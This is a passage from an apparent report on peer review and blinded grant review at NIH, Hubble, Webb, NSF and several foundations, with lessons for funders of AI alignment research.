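None of these agreement rates measures whether the judges were right. Suppose reviewers must choose between a fashionable technique that will fail and a plainer one that will work, and each has a 90% chance of preferring the fashionable one. Two reviewers will agree 82% of the time, a higher rate than the TASTE researchers reached on their selected pairs. A panel of three deciding by majority vote will choose the wrong technique 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single reviewer.

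The agreement among researchers in TASTE could partly reflect shared taste. All ten came through two neighbouring institutions, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation. They were asked for preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", which may have led them to predict the common opinion as well as form their own. The results also give slight evidence of shared taste. When five models judged which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' choices at between 0.36 and 0.51. For importance to safety, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.23. The models may be poor judges of importance, and funders have good reason to want new ideas. But a field that rewards novelty will tend to neglect replications and simple first steps, such as the jailbreak check.

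Scoring proposals against later publications has the same problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and scored the proposals by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. This measures how well a model anticipates a field, so a proposal to avoid a dead end would score badly if the field spent 2026 pursuing it.

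Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence could partly check whether the reviewers had been right. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers, most of which they traced to other venues, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations also follow fashion, so this is weak evidence about scientific value. Still, it suggests that a funder should trust reviewers more when they reject a proposal as hopeless than when they rank one good proposal above another.

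## Removing names from NIH grant applications

Unlike the researchers in TASTE, NIH's reviewers know who is applying. Until 2025, they usually scored the investigator and the institution as well as the science, so a well-known scientist at a rich university could benefit both from those two scores and from a halo effect on the others.

NIH began to look into removing names from grant applications after Ginther and colleagues reported in 2011 that Black applicants were 55% as likely as white applicants to win its grants between 2000 and 2006. Advisers to NIH's director recommended an experiment with anonymous applications. Nakamura and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*.

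### The redaction experiment

The experiment used 1,200 real applications that NIH had first reviewed in 2014 and 2015 for the R01, its main grant for research projects. Black principal investigators had submitted 400 of them, nearly 80% of all R01 applications from Black investigators in those years. Another 400 came from white investigators and matched the first set on original score, broad area of science, gender, career stage, degree, the institution's NIH funding and two other features. The last 400 were a random sample of white investigators' applications.

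A contractor's staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each application. The contractor then recruited six new reviewers per application and gave three the original and three the redacted copy. The 2,116 reviewers wrote 7,155 reviews, scoring each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). They worked alone, without the panel discussion that NIH normally holds.

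| | Standard form | Redacted form |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who correctly guessed that a Black applicant was Black | 58% | 28% |
| Reviewers who correctly guessed that a white applicant was white | 93% | 87% |
| White applicants' advantage, matched applications (Cohen's d) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Redaction halved white applicants' advantage because their scores worsened. In the matched sets, white applicants' scores worsened by 0.16 points on average and Black applicants' by 0.04, which is close to no change.

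The preregistered main test was whether redaction affected the two groups differently. On the matched applications, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). If redaction had affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would have appeared about one time in six. A second test, which used the random white sample and was not preregistered, was significant. Nakamura and colleagues gave more weight to the similar pattern in both comparisons than to the p-values. That is reasonable, although both comparisons used the same 400 applications from Black investigators. The experiment was also small for the effect the team was looking for. By the team's calculation, it had a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which implies only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

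The advantage of 0.20, which the team thought most likely came from regression to the mean, is not a measure of racial bias. The matched applications had earned the same scores in NIH's original review, so they should have scored equally again in standard form. But white investigators' applications scored better on average, so one with a score low enough to match was more likely to have had unlucky reviewers the first time, and new reviewers tended to rate it higher. The estimated effect of redaction does not have this problem, because the team compared each application with a redacted copy of itself.

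A difference of 0.20 standard deviations counts as small, but it matters near a cut-off. If scores are normally distributed and 20% of white applicants meet the cut-off, about 15% of a group whose average score is 0.20 standard deviations worse will meet it. Halving the gap raises that to about 17%.

Redaction affected scores much less than ordinary disagreement between reviewers did. A quarter of the applications scored better by at least two-thirds of a point in redacted form than in standard form, and another quarter scored worse by at least a full point, mostly because different reviewers read the two versions.

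### Reputation or writing style

Nakamura and colleagues offered two explanations for why white applicants scored worse after redaction. The first is that redaction removed a halo effect. White applicants were more likely to have the reputation, connections and prestigious employer that produce one, so they had more to lose. If so, blinded review is fairer and would remain so.

The second explanation is that the redacted applications were worse documents. Applicants had written them for reviewers who would know their identity. A leading user of some technique might have relied on their name instead of describing the method, so removing the name left out information the reviewer needed. This would mostly hurt senior applicants, who are disproportionately white. The benefit of blinding would then disappear once applicants learned to write for blinded review.

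Reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution had little NIH funding gave worse scores, even after the team controlled for the institution's actual funding and the quality of the writing. This looks like a halo effect for institutions, although reviewers guessed after scoring, so a poor opinion of the science may have prompted the guess. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant was Black gave slightly better scores, possibly because some suspected that the study was about race and tried not to seem prejudiced.

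About 28% of those who reviewed redacted applications disagreed that anonymised applications could get a fair, thorough and competent review. When the team excluded reviews by people who had correctly identified the applicant, the results barely changed. This is weaker evidence against a halo effect than it seems, because even if a halo caused the whole 0.16, removing the fifth of reviewers who had recognised the applicant should have raised it only to about 0.20, a change too small to notice.

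A funder could separate the explanations by asking applicants to write for anonymous review from the start, then showing the names to only half the reviewers. The applications would be complete without names, so if well-known applicants scored higher with the reviewers who saw their names, the difference would come from their reputation.

### The cost of redaction and the chance of recognition

Redacting one application took two to eight hours, and checking it took another two to four. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2026) reports that NIH's main review centre handled 66,697 applications in 2024. Redacting and checking them all would have taken between 270,000 and 800,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 130 to 400 people. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that NIH could not redact applications at scale and suggested that applicants remove their own names, as applicants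 for time on the Hubble Space Telescope do.

Even this careful redaction leaked. In 21% of the reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer correctly named the investigator or research group. If each of three reviewers has a 21% chance of recognising the applicant, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51.

So about half of all applications would have at least one reviewer who knew whose work it was. Biomedical research is a very large field, and recognition would probably be more common in a small one. If, for illustration, each alignment reviewer had a 60% chance of recognising the applicant, the chance that at least one of three would do so is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

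Blinding would still be of some use even then. If the three reviewers score separately and the funder averages their scores, the fraction of the halo that remains in the average is roughly the fraction of reviewers who recognised the applicant, or about a fifth when recognition is 21% and three-fifths when it is 60%. Discussion makes blinding less effective, because a reviewer who knows the author can tell the others, or argue for the proposal with more confidence than the text justifies.

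Leaks also favour well-known applicants, whom reviewers are most likely to recognise. A partly blinded review may therefore preserve the advantage a leading group gets from its reputation while hiding a competent newcomer's more modest record.

### Changing the names instead

In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) collected 48 R01 proposals. NIH had funded half of them at the first attempt and initially turned down the other half. The researchers replaced each investigator's name with invented names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, using first names such as Greg, Laurie, Jamal and Latoya. The 412 scientists in the main analysis each reviewed three proposals for $300. Two of the three appeared under white men's names, and the third under a name suggesting one of the other three groups.

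The names made little difference. The same proposals scored 0.11 points better under white women's names than under white men's, 0.15 better under Black women's and 0.13 worse under Black men's, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The team had defined the smallest difference of practical importance as half a point, a quarter of the gap between its stronger and weaker proposals, and it could rule out a difference that large for each group. It also reanalysed the data using 4,536 combinations of reasonable analytical choices, and almost none of the results showed significant bias in favour of white or male applicants.

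This result is compatible with the redaction experiment. The half-point threshold is more than twice the gap of about 0.2 points between matched white and Black applicants in that experiment, and Forscher and colleagues could not exclude a penalty of up to 0.4 points for Black men.

The two teams also removed different information. Forscher and colleagues replaced the real investigator's name with an invented one that had no reputation attached, and tried to screen out reviewers who knew the real investigator. They left the institution unchanged in every version. Their design could therefore detect whether reviewers responded to the race or sex that a name implied, but not whether they favoured famous people or universities. They acknowledged this and pointed to an earlier study of conference reviewing in which famous authors and prestigious institutions received more favourable reviews.

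Together, the two experiments suggest that NIH's reviewers react little to an unfamiliar name, and that any sizeable advantage comes from reputation, institution or the quality of the application. The redaction experiment is ambiguous, but it is the more relevant of the two for an alignment funder worried that well-known laboratories crowd out unknown applicants.

### Anonymous review for Transformative Research Awards

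NIH next tried having applicants anonymise their own applications, starting with the 2021 Transformative Research Awards, which support unusually risky projects and require no preliminary data. NIH's *Update on HRHR Outreach and Anonymized Review Pilot* (2021) explained that US law requires its reviewers to consider the investigator and the institution, so reviewers had to see the names before giving their final scores.

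The review went through these steps:

1. Applicants removed names, honours and identifying citations from a one-page summary and from the main research plan. NIH staff checked both.
2. An editorial board of 25 scientists with broad expertise read the summaries and chose the most promising.
3. Specialists, three to an application, read the summary and the plan and wrote comments.
4. The board gave preliminary scores, still without names. It then read the complete applications, discussed them and gave final scores.

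NIH hired an outside institute to evaluate the trial. Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of an NIH Anonymized Review Process*, found that 16 of the 176 applications had broken the anonymity rules. None of the board members who answered the survey could identify an applicant. The specialists reported recognising the applicant, laboratory, institution or a collaborator in 20 of 104 reviews (19%), mostly from an unusual method or a specialised topic. Eight of them later gave the evaluators a name, and seven were right.

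The rate is close to the 21% in the redaction experiment, even though these applicants anonymised their own applications. The survey also allows a rough check on the calculation for three reviewers, which assumed that they recognised applicants independently of one another. The 17 reviewers whom the evaluators could trace were reading 15 different applications, about as many as independence predicts. If a few applications had been recognisable to everyone and the rest to no one, those reviewers would have been reading only about nine.

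Anonymity made some judgments harder. Reviewers said they had enough information to assess a project's significance in 88% of the specialist reviews, but its feasibility in only 62%. Many wanted to see the investigator's publications, experience or facilities. Others complained that they could not review rigorously without a list of references, which applicants had left out to avoid identifying themselves.

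A quarter of the applicants who answered the survey said that anonymity had affected their decision to apply, often because they expected less bias. The 2021 applicant pool had a smaller share of men and larger shares of Black and Hispanic applicants than the 2010 to 2020 pools. The winners did not differ significantly from the applicants in sex, race or ethnicity, but there were too few winners to be sure. The range of institutions did not widen. NIH did not review the same applications with names attached, so nobody can tell which awards anonymity changed.

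NIH ended the practice in 2025. NIH's *Concept Clearance of Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program NOFOs* (2025) attributes the change to a new review system that puts less emphasis on the investigator and institution. An advisory council approved the renewal of the awards that April, and the minutes of NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2025) contain no discussion of dropping anonymity. NIH's (2026) call for the next round keeps the board and the specialists but has no anonymous stage.

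### Judging the applicant as sufficient or not

NIH has used the new system, the Simplified Review Framework, for most research project grants since summer 2025, according to its *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework*. Reviewers previously scored five criteria from 1 to 9: significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment (the institution and its resources). The framework groups these into three factors. Reviewers still score the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the third factor, investigator and environment, and decide only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project. They then give an overall score from 1 to 9, which cannot be better than the score for importance.

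NIH wanted, among other things, to reduce the influence of reputation, which Reed said made it harder for less well-known investigators and institutions to compete. A yes-or-no judgment of whether applicants can do the work should help capable newcomers, because a more famous applicant can't get a better rating than they do on that criterion.

Reed's early results come from a regression on 31,432 sets of scores from the first round. A one-point change in the importance score was associated with a 0.47-point change in the overall score, and a one-point change in the rigour and feasibility score with a 0.54-point change. The judgment of expertise and resources was associated with a difference of only 0.11 points. In an analysis of applications from 2010 to 2013, approach had more than twice the weight of significance. Reviewers now appear to give more weight to whether a project is worth doing.

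The results are much less informative about reputation. The investigator score already had little weight of its own in the older analysis, with a coefficient of 1.0 compared with 7.6 for approach. A halo effect would mostly work through the other scores, for example when a reviewer trusts a thin description of a method because of who wrote it. This can still happen under the new framework because reviewers see the names. In the 2026 call for Transformative Research Awards, NIH asks reviewers scoring the approach to consider the evidence that the investigators will carry out the project rigorously.

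Reed did not compare the success rates of well-known and lesser-known applicants before and after the change, which would be a more direct test. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 led NIH to make emergency changes to its reviews soon after the framework began.

### Hiding names in a small field

Unlike NIH, a private alignment funder is not legally required to consider the applicant, so it could adapt the design of the Transformative Research Award trial more freely. Machine-learning researchers from outside AI safety would first read anonymous one-page summaries, since they are less likely to recognise the applicants. Specialists would then assess the full plans, and the funder would reveal the names only when deciding whether the team could do the work.

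The reviewers least likely to recognise an author are also the least likely to understand why the problem matters, as with some of MIRI's outside reviewers. Anonymous generalists might be good at judging proposals for experiments on existing models but bad at judging an unfamiliar theoretical programme. The funder could let each specialist reinstate a summary that the generalists had rejected.

The size of the halo could also differ in alignment. Reviewers who cannot check a result may rely more on the applicant's reputation than NIH's reviewers do. But reputation may also be a larger share of the information they have, so hiding it could remove useful information along with the bias.

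A funder could measure the halo from review scores alone. If alignment reviewers' scores varied as much as NIH's, detecting an average effect of 0.16 points would take about 470 applications with six reviews each. That is over 2,800 reviews, or between two and five from every person in technical AI safety. Detecting an effect of half a point would take only about 50 applications and 300 reviews. But if 60% of the reviewers recognised the authors even with names removed, that half-point effect would shrink to a measured 0.2 points, and the funder would need about 300 applications to detect it.

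## Anonymous proposals at the Hubble telescope, the NSF and two foundations

NIH tried anonymous review in one award scheme and gave it up after a few years. Astronomers have used it for Hubble Space Telescope proposals since 2018, although many know one another's work well enough to guess who wrote a proposal.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore allocates Hubble's observing time. In each round, called a cycle and usually held once a year, outside astronomers judge roughly 1,000 proposals, and about a fifth succeed. STScI began hiding applicants' names because of a gap between men's and women's success rates. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women in every cycle from 11 to 21. The gap in any single cycle could have been chance, but if neither sex had an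 advantage, men would lead in all eleven cycles only about once in 2,000 tries. The gap did not depend on how many women sat on a panel. It was smaller among proposal leaders who had earned their doctorates since 2000.

### From partial masking to full anonymity

*Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) describes how STScI hid the names in stages. In 2014 and 2015, STScI removed the principal investigator's name from the front page and file name but left full names in the body of the application. In 2016 it reduced first names to initials. In 2017 it listed the whole team alphabetically, which made it hard to tell who the leader was.

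STScI also hired Johnson, who had advised businesses and scientific groups on bias, to watch the 2017 review. Strolger and Natarajan (2019), in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, report that she and Kirk saw no gender bias in the grades reviewers gave while working alone, but did see it in the panel meetings, where much of the talk was about the applicants' track records. Johnson and Kirk recommended anonymity for the discussions, and in 2018 STScI removed all names from what reviewers read.

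By 2026 the review of a typical small or medium-sized proposal went through these steps, which Peeples (2026), in *HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation*, sets out:

1. Four or five panel members grade the anonymous proposal separately. STScI averages the grades and drops the weaker proposals.
2. The panel discusses and regrades the rest. An STScI scientist listens and can stop any discussion that strays from the proposal's merits.
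3. The panel agrees on a ranking, and STScI freezes it.
4. STScI reveals the names on the recommended proposals, and the panel reads a separate statement of each team's expertise.
5. If the panel thinks a team cannot do the work, it tells STScI's director, who decides.

STScI's *Dual Anonymous Proposals Guide for Reviewers* rules out replacing a disqualified proposal with a lower-ranked one, so a panel cannot use the last two steps to promote a favourite by finding fault with a higher-ranked team.

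According to Jones (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, the check had never eliminated a proposal in eight years. That is weak evidence that every team was competent, because Jones tells panels to look for "10-sigma outliers" and not to count inexperience with Hubble data, or a failure to publish earlier data, as a serious deficiency. Peeples says the check exists partly to calm astronomers' worries about anonymous review. Most panels skipped it in 2018, when it was optional, but they now have to spend about 20 minutes on it.

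### Writing without claiming one's own work

Applicants must still cite the relevant literature, including their own papers, but in the third person. In Jones's example, "in our recent analysis, we showed" becomes "in a recent analysis, Tinsley et al. (2015) showed". Applicants cite their own unpublished discoveries as a "private communication" from the discoverer. A team with its own unreleased software writes that it will use the program "by prior agreement with the developers".

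Applicants may not describe the team, even without names. Under the rules for the James Webb Space Telescope, which STScI also runs, they may not tell reviewers that a project is a student's thesis, according to *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026). Reviewers must assume that the team can do the work and must not guess who is on it. Jones advises them to call the proposal "it" and avoid "they".

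Few applicants seriously breach the anonymity rules. *Hubble Cycle 33 Proposal Selection* (Watkins and Hamanowicz, 2025) reports that STScI disqualified five of 833 submissions for breaching anonymity and issued warnings for two more. It disqualified 20 for exceeding the page limit.

Jones describes STScI's aim as making the team's identity ambiguous and moving attention to the science. STScI does not claim that a determined reviewer could never identify a team. This goal is more modest than that of NIH's redaction experiment, and it depends as much on what panels may discuss as on what they can see. In 2018 STScI removed the names, banned talk about the team and put a monitor in each room, so any benefit could have come from any of the three changes.

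### The gap between men and women

Johnson and Kirk analysed 15,545 applications, 3,533 of them led by women, from 16 cycles. Before the changes, women's success rate was 5.0 percentage points below men's. In the five cycles after the changes began, it was 2.4 points below. Women's rate rose by about two points, and men's hardly changed.

The reduction in the gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Four of the five later cycles used partial masking, which left surnames in the application, so the result mostly reflects the effect of making the leader's sex less obvious and provides little evidence about the effect of hiding who the applicants are.

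Johnson and Kirk also examined about 25,000 grades that reviewers gave before meeting. In Cycle 21, the last before the changes, male reviewers graded women's proposals 0.09 standard deviations worse than men's. In Cycles 24 to 26, male reviewers graded the two groups equally. Johnson and Kirk called this very strong evidence of bias, but it rests on a small difference in a single earlier cycle. The test for whether male reviewers' grading changed relative to female reviewers' was also again close to the significance threshold (p = 0.048).

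| Cycles | What reviewers saw | Men's success rate | Women's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 21 | Full names | 23% | 19% |
| 22 to 25 | Partly masked names | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| 26 | No names | 8.0% | 8.7% |

The last row attracted the most attention because it was the first time in STScI's records that women had done better than men. The round was small and unusual. Mother Jones' *What Happens When You Double Blind Astronomers?* (2018) reports that 12 of 138 proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 28 of 351 led by men. With one fewer success, women would have had a fractionally lower success rate than men.

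*ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) notes that proposals led by men again had a higher success rate than those led by women in Cycles 27 to 29. Over a longer period, the gap still looks smaller than it was: *HST Cycle 32* (Watkins, 2024) gives an average of five percentage points before full anonymity and one point after it. In a cycle with 800 proposals, 30% of them led by women, chance alone typically shifts the gap by about three points. Averaged over six such cycles, the uncertainty is still more than one point, so the remaining gap could easily be zero.

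Some of the fall might have happened without blinding. Reid had already found a smaller gap among younger astronomers, and women's share of proposals rose from 19% in 2001 to 28% in 2018. As older applicants retired, the overall gap would probably have narrowed under any review system. The European X-ray telescope XMM-Newton is a rough comparison. Its reviewers see applicants' names, but *ESA Science Programme Missions* found that its outcomes for men and women were similar to those at Hubble after blinding, and that there was no strong case for changing the system. The ALMA radio observatory in Chile now has applicants review one another's proposals without names. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) found that women's and men's proposals ranked about equally both under that system and under the panels it replaced.

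Donahue reports in *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review* that women with doctorates from before 2000 did no better at Hubble after blinding, and perhaps worse, though there were few of them. In Webb's first cycle, which was anonymous from the start, 18% of senior women and 14% of senior men succeeded, compared with about 25% of everyone else. Anonymity may have removed an advantage that senior applicants of both sexes used to get from their names.

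### More first-time leaders

The change in who leads the winning teams is much larger. Before full anonymity, about 5% of successful principal investigators were leading a Hubble programme for the first time. Since then the figure has been around 30%. In Cycle 33 it was 41 of 136, according to Watkins and Hamanowicz, compared with about seven at the old rate. A gradual change in astronomers' ages could not produce so large and sudden a jump.

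Donahue suggests that teams may have changed whom they put forward, so the results don't show that reviewers used to turn newcomers away. When reviewers could see names, a team had good reason to list its most eminent member as leader, even if a younger colleague had the idea and would do the work. Anonymity removed that reason, so the same team could win with the same proposal and a different person listed as leader.

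Donahue thinks this would still be an improvement, since younger scientists would get credit for work they were already doing, but it would not mean that new groups were getting telescope time. She proposes comparing the career stages of all applicants before and after the change, which she noted nobody had done. If newcomers' share of applications rose as fast as their share of awards, the teams had changed their behaviour, whereas if it stayed level, the reviewers had changed their decisions. In *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), an advisory committee of early-career space physicists similarly asks agencies to continue anonymous review and to evaluate it using counts of applications and selections by career stage over several cycles.

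### Experience at the Webb telescope

In a 2025 study of Webb's first three cycles, Christopher Williams, a management researcher, found no overall link between the time a programme received and its leader's sex, institution or country. The programmes that got the most time had larger teams or had given up their period of exclusive access to the data. *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'* (Williams, 2026) added two more cycles, for a total of 1,208 programmes.

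The leader's sex still made no overall difference. Men had an advantage in programmes about objects beyond our galaxy and a disadvantage in those about objects within it, for reasons Williams could not identify. Leaders who had already run a Webb programme received about 19% more time than comparable first-timers, an effect that had not been significant in the first three cycles.

One possible reason is that applicants may cite the identification numbers of earlier programmes, and a reviewer who knows who ran those programmes may guess who is applying. Williams also suggests that success gives people the knowledge and confidence to propose bigger projects. His data are not enough to choose between these explanations, because they cover only accepted programmes. They show how much time winners received, but not whether experienced applicants were more likely to win, and a programme may be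 large because its leader asked for more time.

Newcomers still do well at Webb, where 46% of the leaders of successful proposals in Cycle 5 had not led a Webb programme before, according to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz. This figure is not comparable with Hubble's 30%, because Webb had held only four earlier cycles and few people had had the chance to lead a programme there.

STScI never randomly assigned proposals to named or anonymous review at either telescope. The Hubble figures compare different years, with different applicants, panels and rules. Webb has no earlier period of named review for comparison. The studies also did not follow proposals past the award of telescope time, so they cannot show whether anonymous review led to better astronomy.

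### The NSF's Big Pitch

NSF came closer to a controlled comparison in a pilot called the Big Pitch, in which two panels judged the same projects. Applicants to one of its biology programmes submitted the usual 15-page proposal and a two-page version that gave the central idea without names or affiliations. One panel read the long versions and the other read the short ones. *Science* reported in 2012 that over two rounds the panels had chosen largely different projects.

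One winner was Shirley Taylor, a microbiologist at Virginia Commonwealth University whom NIH had turned down twice. Its reviewers had doubted her preliminary results because she had few publications. Some reviewers of her full NSF proposal had the same doubt, but those who read the anonymous version could not raise it. She believed she won the grant because of the anonymous review.

She may be right about her own case, but the pilot cannot show that anonymity made the difference in general. As the physicist Ted Bunn pointed out in *Does NSF know how to design an experiment?*, NSF shortened the proposals and removed the names at the same time. The short version left out most of the method, which alone could have changed the ranking.

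*Big Pitch or Big Lottery?* (Yarkoni, 2012) raised the possibility that two pages are too few to distinguish a very good proposal from a fairly good one, in which case the short-form panel was choosing almost at random. Even two panels reading identical documents would often have disagreed. At the NeurIPS conference, a second committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers. If two panels each picked a fifth of the proposals at random, only a fifth of their choices would match on average. NSF therefore needed to know how much two panels disagree when they read the same version.

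Yarkoni's remedy was to have at least two panels read the short proposals, and preferably two more read the long ones. A full test would use four versions (long and short, each with and without names) and give each version to two panels. If panels reading different versions disagreed no more than panels reading the same one, neither length nor names would matter much. This test would need eight panels and many more proposals than the pilot had, since the pilot led to only about 25 grants.

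NSF planned another round to separate the two effects but does not appear to have published a result. Some funders made changes without waiting for one. Two NSF biology divisions had already moved towards shorter applications by the time *Science* reported on the pilot. The Donaghue Foundation, which funds health research, adopted blinded review partly because of the Big Pitch (Cloud, 2022, *Blinded Peer Review*).

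### Unconventional ideas and broad words

In 2017 the Villum Foundation in Denmark started the Villum Experiment, a grant scheme for unorthodox ideas in science and engineering. Reviewers from other countries judge the applications without knowing who wrote them. Thomas Sinkjær, then the foundation's director of science, defended the scheme in *Fund ideas, not pedigree, to find fresh insight* (2018). He argued that reviewers who can see a record tend to favour people who have already done similar work, and someone with an unusual idea often has no such record. The argument is plausible and fits a young field like AI alignment. But the scheme has no matching group of applications with names attached, so we cannot tell which ideas won because of anonymity.

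The Gates Foundation used blinded review for Grand Challenges Explorations, a programme of $100,000 grants for early ideas in global health and development. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) studied 6,794 proposals that US researchers had submitted between 2008 and 2017. Women received significantly lower scores even though reviewers did not know who the applicants were. The topic, the reviewers' characteristics and the applicants' earlier records did not explain the gap.

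The gap between men and women was no longer significant once the team controlled for the wording of titles and descriptions. The team separated narrow words, which are common in some topics and rare in others, from broad words, which appear about equally often in all topics. Women used more narrow words, men used more broad ones, and reviewers preferred broad ones.

The wording that earned higher scores, including broad language, did not predict better results later, and winning a grant raised women's subsequent scientific output more than men's. Reviewers therefore seem to have been rewarding a style rather than more important ideas. Hiding names cannot correct this, because the style is in the text.

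Alignment proposals probably have a similar problem with insiders' vocabulary. Someone who has spent a year in a safety fellowship knows which terms reviewers use and which threat models they take seriously, while a physicist or security engineer with an equally good idea may not. A funder could reduce this advantage by asking every applicant the same short questions, such as what they will measure and what result would prove them wrong.

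### A Hubble-style review for alignment grants

Hubble's design would be the most useful of these for an alignment funder to copy. Reviewers rank anonymous proposals and freeze the ranking before they look at the teams. This would suit open calls that attract many comparable projects, but not a grant to a whole organisation such as MIRI, where the people are much of what the funder is paying for.

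Astronomers run anonymous review in communities no larger than technical AI safety, which has 600 or more people, so the field's size is less of an obstacle than it seems. Hubble's Cycle 34 proposals named 3,511 different investigators, or about 440 for each of the eight subject panels. It is not known how often Hubble's reviewers correctly identify applicants. Jones tells them that their guesses are often wrong but gives no rate, whereas NIH's reviewers recognised about a fifth of applicants. An alignment funder could measure this by asking its reviewers to guess who each applicant is after scoring.

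Even where anonymity fails, the rule against discussing the team could help. Johnson and Kirk saw the bias arise in conversation, and a chair can stop a conversation about someone's reputation even if the panel knows the name. This rule is the easiest part of the Hubble system to adopt, and a foundation whose staff decide without outside reviewers could use it in its own meetings.

The check on the team would have to be stricter than Hubble's. STScI operates the telescope, reviews the technical plan and eventually makes the data public, so other astronomers can still use what an incompetent team collected. An alignment grant mostly pays salaries, and if the team cannot do the work, there may be nothing for others to use. The funder should expect to reject some highly ranked proposals at this stage. It could keep STScI's safeguard by requiring a written, project-specific reason for each rejection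 and carrying the money over to the next round instead of giving it to the runner-up.

Staff who know the names would also have to look for repeat applications, which anonymous reviewers cannot easily spot. Webb received a record 2,930 proposals for Cycle 5, and STScI warned applicants against using generative AI to submit as many proposals as possible. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz add that the people who submitted the most won nothing.

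The greatest loss would be in proposals that build on the applicants' own unpublished work. Hubble's rules let applicants cite such work as a private communication, but reviewers then cannot tell whether the applicants made the discovery or heard about it. This may not matter much for telescope time, since the discovery can be observed no matter who made it. In alignment, the applicants may be the only people who understand an unfinished proof or can run an experimental system that took them a year to build. Their claim that they can take the next step is a large part of the case for funding them.

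Third-person citation can also mislead reviewers. If a proposal extends an agenda that only three people work on, reviewers will assume that one of them wrote it. If a newcomer wrote it, they may benefit from a famous researcher's reputation or suffer from the panel's dislike of that researcher.

A staff member could solve part of the problem by inspecting the unpublished material and telling the panel that it exists and that the applicants have the right to use it. This would be enough for a dataset or a piece of software, but not for something like MIRI's confidential work on logical induction in 2016, because the value of any proposal to extend that work depended on whether the result was as good as MIRI believed. A panel could have judged that only by reading the work, which would have revealed whose it was.

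## Funding scientists on their record: HHMI and NIH compared

When the value of a proposal depends on what the applicants have already done, a funder can stop hiding that work and judge the proposal mainly on it. A record is much harder to fake than a plan, because an applicant can write a persuasive plan in a few weeks, perhaps with a language model's help, but needs years to produce a body of results that other scientists have used. A record can also show what a plan cannot, such as whether someone finishes projects, admits when an experiment has failed, and trains students who go on to do good work.

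Another argument for funding scientists on their record is that they can change course as soon as their plan stops looking sensible. Scientists funded for a project have promised particular experiments and may have to justify dropping them. In a field where nobody is sure which problems matter, the freedom to change course could be more valuable than a well-reviewed plan.

### Investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

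The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private American charity that employs biomedical scientists and pays for their research while they stay at their universities. Its policy is to fund people instead of projects. In the 1990s it appointed investigators for five years at a time and usually renewed their appointments at least once. When it did not renew an investigator, it reduced their support gradually over about two years. NIH grants paid for planned experiments, came up for review sooner, and stopped if the renewal failed.

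Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether these terms changed what scientists attempted. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but depended mainly on NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their career up to that point, and gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher chance. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since the appointments, so that any lasting difference between the groups would cancel out.

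HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that were among the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, defined as papers with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than the scientist's least successful work before the appointment.

The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem. Azoulay and colleagues reasoned that if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, one would not expect them to fail more often. But the investigators published more papers of every kind, so flops made up about the same share of their output as in the comparison group (1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97), while the share of top papers was about 40% higher. The subjects they worked on are better evidence of exploration, because these changed after the appointment in ways that suggested new lines of research.

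HHMI's panels chose these investigators and may have seen promise in them that publication counts and prizes do not show. Weighting can correct only for what the researchers measured. HHMI also gave its investigators longer grants, more freedom and generous budgets together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

A more basic problem is that the comparison hardly tests whether track records identify outstanding scientists better than proposals do. Both groups had won competitive awards for their early work, and the team weighted them to make their records as similar as possible, so the measured record cannot explain the difference in later output. That difference is evidence for giving long, flexible grants to people who are already outstanding.

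An alignment funder could copy HHMI's terms without copying how it selects scientists. For example, it could choose among anonymous proposals and then let the winners change direction. HHMI's review at the end is harder to copy. HHMI could tolerate early failure because it would eventually see whether an investigator had made important discoveries, and biologists broadly agree on what those are. After five years of theoretical alignment research, the funder might be no better able to judge the work than it was at the start.

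### What NIH's scores predict

If reviewers' scores reflected only the applicant's record, NIH could ignore proposals and rank people by their publications. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this possibility in 2015, using 137,215 R01 grants NIH had awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH converts each review panel's scores into percentiles, where lower is better. A grant at the 5th percentile did better than about 95% of the applications the panel reviewed. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years of its approval, and the citations those papers had received by 2013.

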